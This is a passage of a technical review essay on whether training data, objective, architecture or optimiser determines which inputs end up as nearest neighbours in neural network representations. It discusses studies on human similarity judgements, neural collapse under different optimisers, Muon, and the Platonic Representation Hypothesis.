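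Label smoothing trains a classifier to give slightly less confident answers, and the cosine-based objective scores classes by angle. These changes to the objective changed accuracy by seven points, while the three architectures in the first row differed by little more than one point. SimCLR, a contrastive method, did better than SwAV, which uses no negative examples, even though SwAV classified ImageNet more accurately.

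Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that scale and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with people, while the dataset and objective mattered much more. AlexNet scored 50.5% on agreement, about the same as ResNet-50, although AlexNet was some 20 points less accurate on ImageNet. They found the same pattern in two other sets of human judgements, in which people arranged images on a screen by similarity.

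The conclusion about architecture is less secure for transformers. The controlled comparison covered 16 networks trained with the same objective, all convolutional. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with the standard objective on ImageNet, scored 42.0%, nine points below ResNet-50. The transformer came from a different source and had different training settings, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from its architecture.

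Later studies have not settled this. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* (2025) also found that CLIP and supervised classifiers matched the THINGS judgements better than networks trained without labels, but it did not control for architecture or dataset. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) supports the finding about objectives, because networks trained on very broad labels matched human judgements better than CLIP, networks trained on 1,000 classes, or DINO, which learns without labels. For language models, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier studies in which larger models matched people better, so the finding about scale may not extend to text. It also notes that few analyses separate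 the effects of scale, architecture, data and objective.

Networks can also agree with people for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) identifies the properties that best explain the odd-one-out choices of people and of VGG-16. Human choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether something was food. VGG-16 and four other networks relied more on visual properties, such as being round or green. This shared visual bias could come from something else the networks have in common, such as the task of classifying photographs, so it doesn't establish an effect of architecture.

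### Agreement with people and unchanged neighbours

Two networks can score equally on the odd-one-out test and still have different neighbours. Each test uses three objects drawn at random from 1,854, so an object appears with any of its five nearest neighbours in only about 0.5% of its tests. Most choices depend on broad distinctions, such as animals versus furniture, and provide little evidence of which animals are closest to an elephant.

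Adjusting a representation to match human similarity judgements better can change most of its closest neighbours. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) describes linear transformations of CLIP's representation space that were learned to make it match the THINGS judgements better. One was trained only to improve this match, apart from a penalty on large weights, and it kept the same closest neighbour for just 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Another was also trained to preserve local similarities. It kept the closest neighbour for 76.3% of the photographs and agreed with people only marginally less.

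Human judgements are also an imperfect standard for distances. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence that people's similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context, whereas the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. The similar scores of Inception-V1, ResNet-50 and NASNet-L are therefore good evidence that these architectures match human judgements about equally well, but the six nearest neighbours of an elephant could still be different in each architecture.

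## The view that the optimiser sets them

Two networks with the same data, objective and architecture can end training with different weights. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects both how quickly a network trains and what kind of network results.

The loss of a neural network has many low points. Networks at different low points can fit the training data about equally well and still differ inside, and the path an optimiser takes determines which low point it reaches. If the loss were shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, every optimiser that works would end up there, and optimisers would differ only in speed. On this view, the architecture allows a range of functions, and the optimiser limits which of them training can find.

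To apply to neighbours, the argument also requires that the solutions differ in which inputs they place close together, a step Pascanu and colleagues do not discuss. This can happen in an invented network with two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies one input coordinate by a weight, so the input $(x_1,x_2)$ has the representation $(w_1x_1,\,w_2x_2)$, and the output is the sum of these two numbers. The only training example is the input $(2,1)$ with the target 5, so any weights with $2w_1+w_2=5$ fit it perfectly.

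Both weights start at zero. The gradient for $w_1$ is always twice the gradient for $w_2$, so gradient descent moves $w_1$ twice as fast and stops at $(2,1)$. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplified version of Adam, moves both weights equally and stops at $(5/3,\,5/3)$. The table shows the resulting distances in representation space between the input $(0,0)$ and two other inputs.

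| Input | Distance after gradient descent | Distance after sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Both networks have zero training loss, but the nearest neighbour of $(0,0)$ differs between them. The points of lowest loss in this example form a single straight line, so the argument holds whenever there is more than one solution, even without the rugged loss surface that Pascanu and colleagues emphasise. But real training sets constrain the weights far more than the single training example does here.

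### How well the steps of the argument hold up

Equally good solutions can have different neighbours, because a later layer can undo a stretch of the representation space. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying all the weights into one neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the outputs unchanged. It is an open question whether common optimisers differ in which of these solutions they reach.

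Pascanu and colleagues tested this on small networks with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together, whereas Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. They expected SGD and Adam to overshoot in many directions and then correct the overshoot, leaving representations spread over more directions than the task needs.

In one experiment, networks with a single hidden layer were trained with SGD, AdamW or Shampoo from identical starting weights. They learned three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The Shampoo network remembered the earlier versions best, and its representations had the lowest effective rank. In another, a network was trained on two digits at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam, it recognised only the last pair well. After training with Shampoo,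 it still recognised some of the earlier digits, and its representations of different digits had lower cosine similarity to one another than with Adam.

Of these measurements, the cosine similarities come closest to a result about neighbours, but they compare whole classes. The networks also did not fit the data equally well, because the Adam network had forgotten most of the digits. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether Adam and Shampoo reach different but equally good solutions. Pascanu and colleagues present their examples as something like thought experiments.

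Another of their examples can be implemented in either the architecture or the optimiser. A method called Powerpropagation replaces each weight $\theta$ with a power of another number, for instance $\theta=\phi|\phi|$, and trains $\phi$ instead. For small steps, this changes $\theta$ by an amount proportional to $|\theta|$ times its gradient, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Many weights stay close to zero, and engineers can delete them with little harm. We can get the same behaviour by keeping the original weights and having the optimiser multiply each gradient by $|\theta|$. Pascanu and colleagues accept the objection that redesigning the model might achieve whatever an optimiser achieves, but they reply that changing the optimiser is sometimes easier and may be the only option for a large model that someone else has already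 trained.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A stronger test of whether equally good solutions differ internally would use two networks that give the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares such a pair. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running either network on every pixel draws the same picture of a skull, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour.

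One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by altering weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, and visitors chose whatever looked interesting.

To get the other network, Kumar and colleagues trained one with SGD to copy the skull. All three attempts using the evolved network's irregular wiring failed, so they rewrote that network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, randomised its weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps. Each step used all 65,536 pixels, so the training did not include the random sampling that makes SGD "stochastic". The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

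Each hidden neuron has an activation for every pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this patchwork a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means several parts of the network separately encode the same regularity, and "entangled" means features that should vary independently affect each other.

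They then changed one weight at a time across a range of values and redrew the picture. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple.

| Picture | Evolved network | Network trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Some weights open the mouth or make an eye wink | Every weight distorts the skull without a recognisable meaning |
| Butterfly | Changes are recognisable and keep the wings symmetrical | Changes often break the symmetry |
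| Apple | One weight swings the stem and leaves the rest alone | Weights that change the apple's size also change its stem |

Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set. Networks that used only ReLU neurons had similar patchworks after training.

These results show that two networks can compute practically the same function in very different ways. But changing a weight moves the network in weight space, while an input's neighbours depend on the distances between representations when the weights are fixed. The appearance of individual neurons is also a poor guide to those distances, because rotating a layer's representation space would scramble the tidy pictures in the evolved network without changing any distance.

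Kumar and colleagues partly tested for such a rotation. They redrew the trained skull network along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and the pictures became only slightly more orderly. Changing the weights in random directions also distorted the trained skull but left the evolved one recognisable. The networks therefore probably differ by more than a rotation, which would mean that at least some distances between pixels differ.

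If every neuron in a layer were perfectly symmetrical, a pixel on the left of the skull and its mirror image on the right would have the same representation, so each would be the other's nearest neighbour. The pictures suggest that the two pixels would usually be further apart in the trained network's patchwork representation. Kumar and colleagues did not measure these distances, although the activations they drew are enough to calculate them.

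Even if the neighbours do differ, we can't conclude from this comparison that the optimiser is the cause. The evolved network had no fixed target, grew from a small network, and descended from networks whose pictures people had selected. Its ancestors produced symmetrical pictures long before any of them produced one that looked like a skull, and Kumar and colleagues think that this order of discovery matters a great deal. They also describe a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce specific Picbreeder pictures. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that searching without a target may matter more than the choice between NEAT and SGD.

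### Six optimisers and neural collapse

*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* comes much closer to changing the optimiser alone. Zhao and colleagues planned 3,888 training runs with two convolutional architectures, ResNet9 and VGG9, on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and with decoupled weight decay. Signum moves every weight by the same amount and uses the averaged gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down. For each of the six resulting optimisers, they planned 108 combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They analysed only the roughly 2,500 runs that reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images.

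Zhao and colleagues measured how far each network was from neural collapse. Four of their measures, all of which are zero at full collapse, are:

- NC0, the length of the sum of the classifier's vectors $w_c$.
- NC1, the spread of each class around its mean, relative to the spread of the class means.
- NC2, the departure of the class means from equal lengths and equal angles.
- NC3, the mismatch between the classifier's vectors and the class means.

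NC0 is new in this work. The centred class means always sum to zero, so classifier vectors that match them up to a common scale must also sum to zero. A network whose NC0 stays above zero therefore cannot be approaching full collapse. The table gives the final values for a ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST, with the change in NC1 since the start of training in brackets.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
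|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 | 0.78 |

NC0 rose during training under AdamW but fell under the other three. Under Signum with decoupled decay, it rose above 3,000. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimisers such as Adam and Signum need coupled weight decay to reach neural collapse. AdamW's NC0 and NC3 stayed higher than Adam's even with much stronger decay, and extending training to 2,000 epochs barely lowered them. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet gave the same result for Adam and AdamW. Early tests on a small vision transformer were less clear, because under both optimisers NC0 first rose and then fell as weight decay increased.

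### Why NC0 stays above zero

NC0 behaves differently because the gradients for the different classes cancel when summed, and taking their signs destroys this cancellation. For an input with representation $h$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the vector of class $c$ is $(p_c-y_c)\,h$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $p_c$ and $y_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero.

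An SGD step therefore leaves the sum of the classifier's vectors, $s=\sum_c w_c$, unchanged, and only weight decay affects it. With decoupled decay, learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$,

$$s_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,s_t .$$

The sum shrinks exponentially. If $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any network that ends in a linear classifier, and they prove a similar result for coupled decay.

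Now suppose the optimiser uses only signs and there are ten classes, all with a predicted probability of 0.1. In a coordinate where $h$ equals 1, the gradient is −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the nine others, which adds up to zero. The signs are −1 and nine times +1, which add up to 8. With $K$ classes, every step pushes this coordinate of $s$ by $\eta(K-2)$ in the same direction. Decoupled decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda$ times its current size. The two balance when the size is

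$$\frac{K-2}{\lambda},$$

which is above zero for three or more classes.

Coupled decay adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient $G$ before the optimiser takes the sign. As the weights grow, the added term eventually outweighs the gradient and flips the sign. The weights then hover around the point where $G+\lambda W=0$, or $W=-G/\lambda$. The gradients for the classes sum to zero, so the classifier's vectors at that point do as well. If the learning rate falls towards zero on a suitable schedule, the hovering dies out and NC0 vanishes. (An overview table in the paper lists the two results for sign descent the wrong way round, but the theorems and their proofs agree with the account here.)

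The theorems about signs cover a much simpler case than the experiments. They assume that the representations have already collapsed and stay fixed while only the classifier learns, and they leave out the running averages that Adam keeps. They explain how AdamW could keep NC0 above zero, but because the representations are fixed, they can't predict anything about neighbours.

### What NC0 leaves out

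A large NC0 doesn't require the neighbours to change at all. Suppose we add the same vector $v$ to every $w_c$. All class scores rise by $v\cdot h$, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. The gradient that reaches the representation also stays the same, because

$$\sum_c (p_c-y_c)(w_c+v)=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,w_c .$$

NC0 measures this common part of the classifier's vectors, which affects neither the predictions nor the direction in which the loss pushes a photograph's representation. NC3 also depends on the classifier, so only NC1 and NC2 of the four measures describe the representations alone.

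On those two, AdamW differs much less from the other optimisers. Even in the table, its within-class spread fell by 97%. We can roughly convert NC1 into a distance. If the classes are equally spaced and the spread is even in all the directions that separate them, two class means are $\sqrt{2(K-1)/\text{NC1}}$ standard deviations apart. For ten classes, this is about 21 standard deviations under Adam and 9 under AdamW. A training image that is 9 standard deviations from the next class will rarely have neighbours from that class. The estimate omits spread in other directions, which NC1 doesn't measure but which could still affect the ranking of neighbours.

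Zhao and colleagues also compared each optimiser's run with the lowest NC3, among runs with over 99% training accuracy. AdamW had an NC1 of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for SGD and 0.04 for Adam, and it also had the lowest NC2. AdamW can therefore produce representations at least as collapsed as those of the other optimisers, even though its classifier does not match those representations. Its best run used a hundred times as much weight decay as the other optimisers' best runs, so the settings matter here as well as the optimiser.

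The fourth property of neural collapse, that the network's prediction matches the nearest class mean, is the measurement closest to label agreement. Zhao and colleagues found that it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other measures. In a separate experiment on MNIST, they kept the total weight decay constant and gradually shifted it from the decoupled form to the coupled one. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy stayed about the same. The choice between Adam and AdamW may therefore have little effect on the labels of an image's neighbours. It could still greatly change which individual images are closest, because that depends on the small differences left within each class.

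The most direct support for Pascanu and colleagues comes from two SGD runs with the same weight decay but different momentum, 0.7 and 0.9. The runs reached almost exactly the same training loss, yet their collapse measures differed considerably. This is what we would expect if the optimiser determines which of several equally good solutions training reaches. But when the gradient is steady, momentum of 0.9 also moves the weights about three times as far per step as momentum of 0.7, so raising the learning rate might have had the same effect.

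### Muon's features

Ruan and colleagues compared Muon with other optimisers on larger networks. They trained the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-S on ImageNet with Adam, SGD and Muon. They also trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, on web text with Adam and Muon. For each model, they kept the data and length of training the same across optimisers and tuned the learning rate separately. Most results are averages over three runs.

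The optimisers were less distinct than their names suggest. In the vision experiments, "Adam" was AdamW, and Ruan and colleagues combined Muon, as is usual, with a second method, which was SGD in ResNet-18 and AdamW in ViT-S. For ViT-S, they also tuned weight decay separately for each optimiser, so the networks they compared may differ in weight decay too.

They tested the vision models on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, and the GPT-2 models on text with typing errors. They scored the vision models by the share of correct answers and the GPT-2 models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

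| Model | Score | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on damaged images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S | Accuracy on damaged images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, 354 million | Perplexity on text with typing errors | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |

Muon did best in every row, though it was only 0.3 points ahead of SGD on ResNet-18. SGD did better than Adam on the convolutional network but worse on the transformer, so the effect of an optimiser depends on the architecture.

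Features learned with Muon also transferred well to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues froze the two vision models and trained linear classifiers on their representations to recognise satellite images, flowers, food and cars. Muon matched or beat the other optimisers in all eight combinations of model and task. They also trained the GPT-2 models further on three sets of instructions, using Adam in every case, and the models first trained with Muon had lower perplexity afterwards.

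All of these comparisons use networks with the same amount of training rather than the same loss. Muon learns in fewer steps, so its networks may have learned more by the time they were compared. That could give them better features even if Muon does not lead to a different kind of solution.

To explain the results, Ruan and colleagues looked at two properties of the hidden layers. The first was an input's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. They estimated it at each layer with a trained linear probe. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. A larger margin means more noise is needed to change the answer. But doubling the classifier's weights would double every margin without moving any representation, so margins don't determine which representations are close together.

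The other property is effective rank. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of representations, it is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Bigr),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.38. Averaged over the 12 layers of ViT-S, the effective rank was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam, although SGD had a higher effective rank than Muon in layers 7 to 10. For the smaller GPT-2, the effective rank was 16.00 for Muon and 11.12 for Adam.

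These are large differences, but effective rank doesn't measure which inputs are close together. If we swapped the representations of an elephant and a minivan, the effective rank would stay the same. The formula doesn't subtract the average representation, so shifting all points by the same amount can change the effective rank even though every Euclidean distance stays the same. For ViT-S, each row of the table was the average of a whole class, which removes the differences between individual photographs.

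Researchers disagree on whether a high effective rank is desirable. Ruan and colleagues take it as a sign of rich features, while Pascanu and colleagues value Shampoo for lowering it. Shampoo is closely related to Muon. It multiplies the gradient matrix $G$ by $(GG^{\top})^{-1/4}$ on the left and $(G^{\top}G)^{-1/4}$ on the right, with both products summed over past steps. If it used only the current gradient $G=P\,\Sigma\,Q^{\top}$, these factors would cancel $\Sigma$ and leave $P\,Q^{\top}$, which is Muon's step without momentum. These similar methods moved effective rank in opposite directions, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the task, since one study used small networks that learned digits in sequence and the other used ordinary training on large datasets.

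### What Muon does to related classes

Ruan and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which we can calculate the distances. The classes form groups of $n$, such as breeds of dog. Each class has one input, which combines two features. The whole group shares the first, which has strength $a$, and only that class has the second, which has strength $b$. A linear classifier learns from these inputs, and the representation is its class scores minus their average.

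The learned representation depends on a single ratio, $\rho$, which compares how strongly it separates groups with how strongly it separates classes within a group. For simplified versions of the two optimisers without running averages, the ratios are

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

Ruan and colleagues use them to prove that, at the same training loss, Muon has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam when there are many groups and classes. The same ratios also determine distances. The squared distance between classes from different groups, divided by the squared distance between classes from the same group, is $1+(\rho^2-1)/n$. This equals

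$$1+\frac{a^2}{b^2}\ \text{ for Muon},\qquad 1+\frac{2a}{b}+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}\ \text{ for Adam}.$$

If the features are equally strong and each group has ten classes, a beagle is 1.4 times as far from a truck as from a poodle under Muon, and 3.6 times as far under Adam. The ratio in the inputs is also 1.4, so Muon preserves the relative distances in the data, while Adam exaggerates the gap between groups. In this model, related classes stand out less clearly from unrelated ones when the effective rank is higher.

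Under both optimisers, though, the classes nearest to the beagle are the other dogs. The optimiser substantially changes the distances but not the neighbours, which the data determine. Real networks have many layers and less regular data, so the optimiser could also change the ranking of neighbours in them.

### The missing comparison of neighbours

These four studies measured the similarity between classes, the effect of changing weights, the spread within classes, margins and effective rank, but none counted neighbours. Each of these measures can change without the neighbours changing, and for most of them the reverse is also true.

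A direct test of the optimiser's effect would train one architecture on one dataset with SGD, Adam, AdamW and Muon. Each set of four runs, one per optimiser, would start from the same weights and use the examples in the same order. The researchers would tune each optimiser's learning rate separately and compare the networks at the same training loss rather than after the same number of steps. They would also report accuracy on new images, since networks with equal training loss can still generalise differently.

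They would then take photographs that none of the networks was trained on and find each one's nearest neighbours at several layers. Label agreement would show whether the optimiser affects how often neighbours share a class, and mutual k-NN would show whether it affects which photographs are neighbours. Using both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity would help identify differences that come only from the lengths of the vectors.

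Mutual k-NN also needs a baseline, because two runs with the same optimiser but different random starting weights will not have identical neighbours. Suppose such runs share 60% of their neighbours. If an SGD run and a Muon run with different starting weights also share about 60%, changing the optimiser matters no more than changing the random start. If they share only 40% but have the same label agreement, the optimiser affects which elephants are close to a given elephant, but not whether its neighbours are elephants.

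The form of weight decay would need its own comparison, with Adam and AdamW each tested at several strengths, because the same decay setting shrinks the weights differently under each. Zhao and colleagues have already done much of the training for this part, since their roughly 2,500 successful runs include all the necessary combinations for small convolutional networks. If they saved the final weights, computing the neighbours would take very little extra work, although they would have to select pairs of runs with similar training loss.

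## Whether separately trained networks agree on neighbours

If the data alone determine which inputs are close together, two networks trained on the same data should give an elephant the same neighbours, even if they differ in objective, architecture and optimiser. If one of those other choices determines the neighbours, changing it should change them. Comparing separately trained networks can therefore help distinguish the four views, but it only tests the choices on which the networks differ. Even if two networks trained with the same optimiser agreed on every neighbour, we would learn nothing about the optimiser's influence.

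Different random starting weights are enough to make two networks disagree somewhat about neighbours, so this disagreement is the baseline for judging any other training choice. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), Kolling, Speicher and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the dot products between its representation and those of all the images, once for each network, then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. Most images scored highly, but about 710 scored below 0.85. Images with lower scores had fewer nearest neighbours in common between the two networks, and the networks disagreed more often about their class.

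### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on one shared representation. They reasoned that photographs and sentences both record the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same underlying structure.

This is a strong form of the view that the training data determine which points are neighbours, and it includes an explanation of why the other choices should matter less over time. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. A larger model can also compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

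Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training set. They grouped the models by how well they transferred to new tasks, then used photographs of places to measure mutual k-NN, the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Models that transferred well shared more neighbours with one another than models that transferred badly did.

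"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. Mutual k-NN takes each image's nearest images in the vision model and its caption's nearest captions in the language model, then counts how many belong to the same image-caption pairs. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text, agreed with the language models most. Its agreement fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs, so training with a new objective and dataset can reduce a network's agreement with others.

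### Similarity that arises by chance

Other work on convergence used scores that compare all pairs of inputs. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version takes the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs in each network, centres the two tables to get $K_A$ and $K_B$, and computes the cosine similarity between them:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

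Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA rises with the width of the layers even when two representations are unrelated. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so two unrelated wide layers produce almost the same table of similarities between inputs, with large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. If each of $n$ inputs has $d$ independent random coordinates, a short calculation gives an expected CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 with 256 dimensions and 0.8 with 4,096.

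The chance level of mutual k-NN is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width. With 1,024 images and $k=10$, it is $10/1023$, or just under 0.01, so two unrelated networks would share about one neighbour for every ten images.

Greater depth inflates both kinds of score. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network give 768 comparisons, and the highest of that many chance scores is well above their average.

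Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and depth together by estimating the chance level directly. They shuffled the inputs so that each image was matched with a random caption, recomputed the score for every pair of layers, and kept the highest. Repeating this hundreds of times gave a threshold $t$ that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right).$$

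In an invented example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 falls to 0.11, while a mutual k-NN score of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.13.

They applied the correction to all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
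|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in adjustment for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These numbers show how agreement changes with capability, not how high it is. A correlation of 0.84 could arise whether the best models shared two in ten neighbours or nine in ten. Under CKA, the increase with capability largely disappeared, but all 204 pairs stayed above chance on both kinds of measure.

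Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks come to agree on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

Their evidence about distances came from a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close points. At its narrowest setting, the corrected scores fell to about zero. But that setting gives two points at a distance of 0.5 a weight of only about four millionths, compared with 1 for a point and itself, so the score could miss real agreement at the distances where most neighbours lie. With a setting five times as wide, agreement reappeared, though it levelled off and then declined slightly for the largest models.

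### Which points are related, and how far apart they are

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that switching from mutual k-NN to CKA changes two things at once. Mutual k-NN looks at small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at the whole space and depends on exact similarities. They separated the two differences with four measures:

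| | Which points are related | Whether their distances also agree |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual k-NN | Mutual k-NN, with shared neighbours weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Shared links of the minimum spanning tree | The same links, weighted in the same way |

A minimum spanning tree joins all the points using the smallest possible total length of links. To build it, we go through all pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. Tree overlap is the share of links that two trees have in common.

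In the earlier example of four dogs (A to D) and two elephants (E and F), each space is a line, so the tree joins the points in order. The first space gives A–B–C–D–E–F and the second gives D–A–C–B–E–F. Both trees contain the links B–C and E–F, so the overlap is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Each tree must also link the dogs to the elephants, however far apart they are, which is why You and colleagues call the measure global.

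You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models and the same correction for chance. Both measures of which points are related stayed above chance for every pair and generally rose with the size of the models. The pairs ranked almost identically on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that networks converge on which points are related at both scales.

To bring in distances, they divided all distances in each space by a typical large one, the 90th percentile. A shared link with lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ then counts for

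$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at $\tau=1$, for 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and for less than 0.0001 at $\tau=0.01$. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained on average.

| Strictness | Local agreement remaining | Global agreement remaining |
|---|---|---|
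| $\tau=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A modest mismatch is enough to produce the apparent collapse in the last row. If the differences in log distance followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, or roughly one-sixth, the values in the local column would be 86%, 38% and 6%. So when two models agree that a point is a neighbour, they may also roughly agree on its relative distance.

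You et al. accept that stricter settings must lower the scores, so they also tested whether agreement still rises with model size. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and local agreement was 0.91 when they ignored distances, 0.74 at $\tau=1$ and 0.29 at the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$. Shrinking every score by the same factor would have left these correlations unchanged. The falling correlations are therefore better evidence than the falling scores that larger models converge less on distances than on neighbours.

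### Doubts about the global result

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object to the claim about global structure because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual k-NN with $k=1$, which would explain why the two measures ranked the pairs so similarly. The remaining shared links were more common than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

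The dogs and elephants have the same pattern. The two links that the trees share, B–C and E–F, each join a point to its nearest neighbour in at least one of the spaces. The only link that does not is the long one between the species, which is D–E in the first tree and B–E in the second.

Shi and colleagues also question whether CKA's trend disappears. The correction uses the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the maximum expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the representations effectively use. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the trend kept the same direction after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on global structure, but the evidence that they converge on neighbours has held up in all three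 studies.

That evidence depends on how many inputs the researchers compare. Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, in which mutual k-NN scores collapsed on larger collections unless $k$ grew in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand images but 0.01% of a hundred thousand, so models must agree on much finer distinctions in the larger collection, such as which of many similar elephants is closest. Two networks can agree on an input's general surroundings without agreeing on its nearest few neighbours, and scores from collections of different sizes are not comparable.

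### Whether agreement carries over to other images

Two networks might also look alike on one kind of image and different on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models. They then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets.

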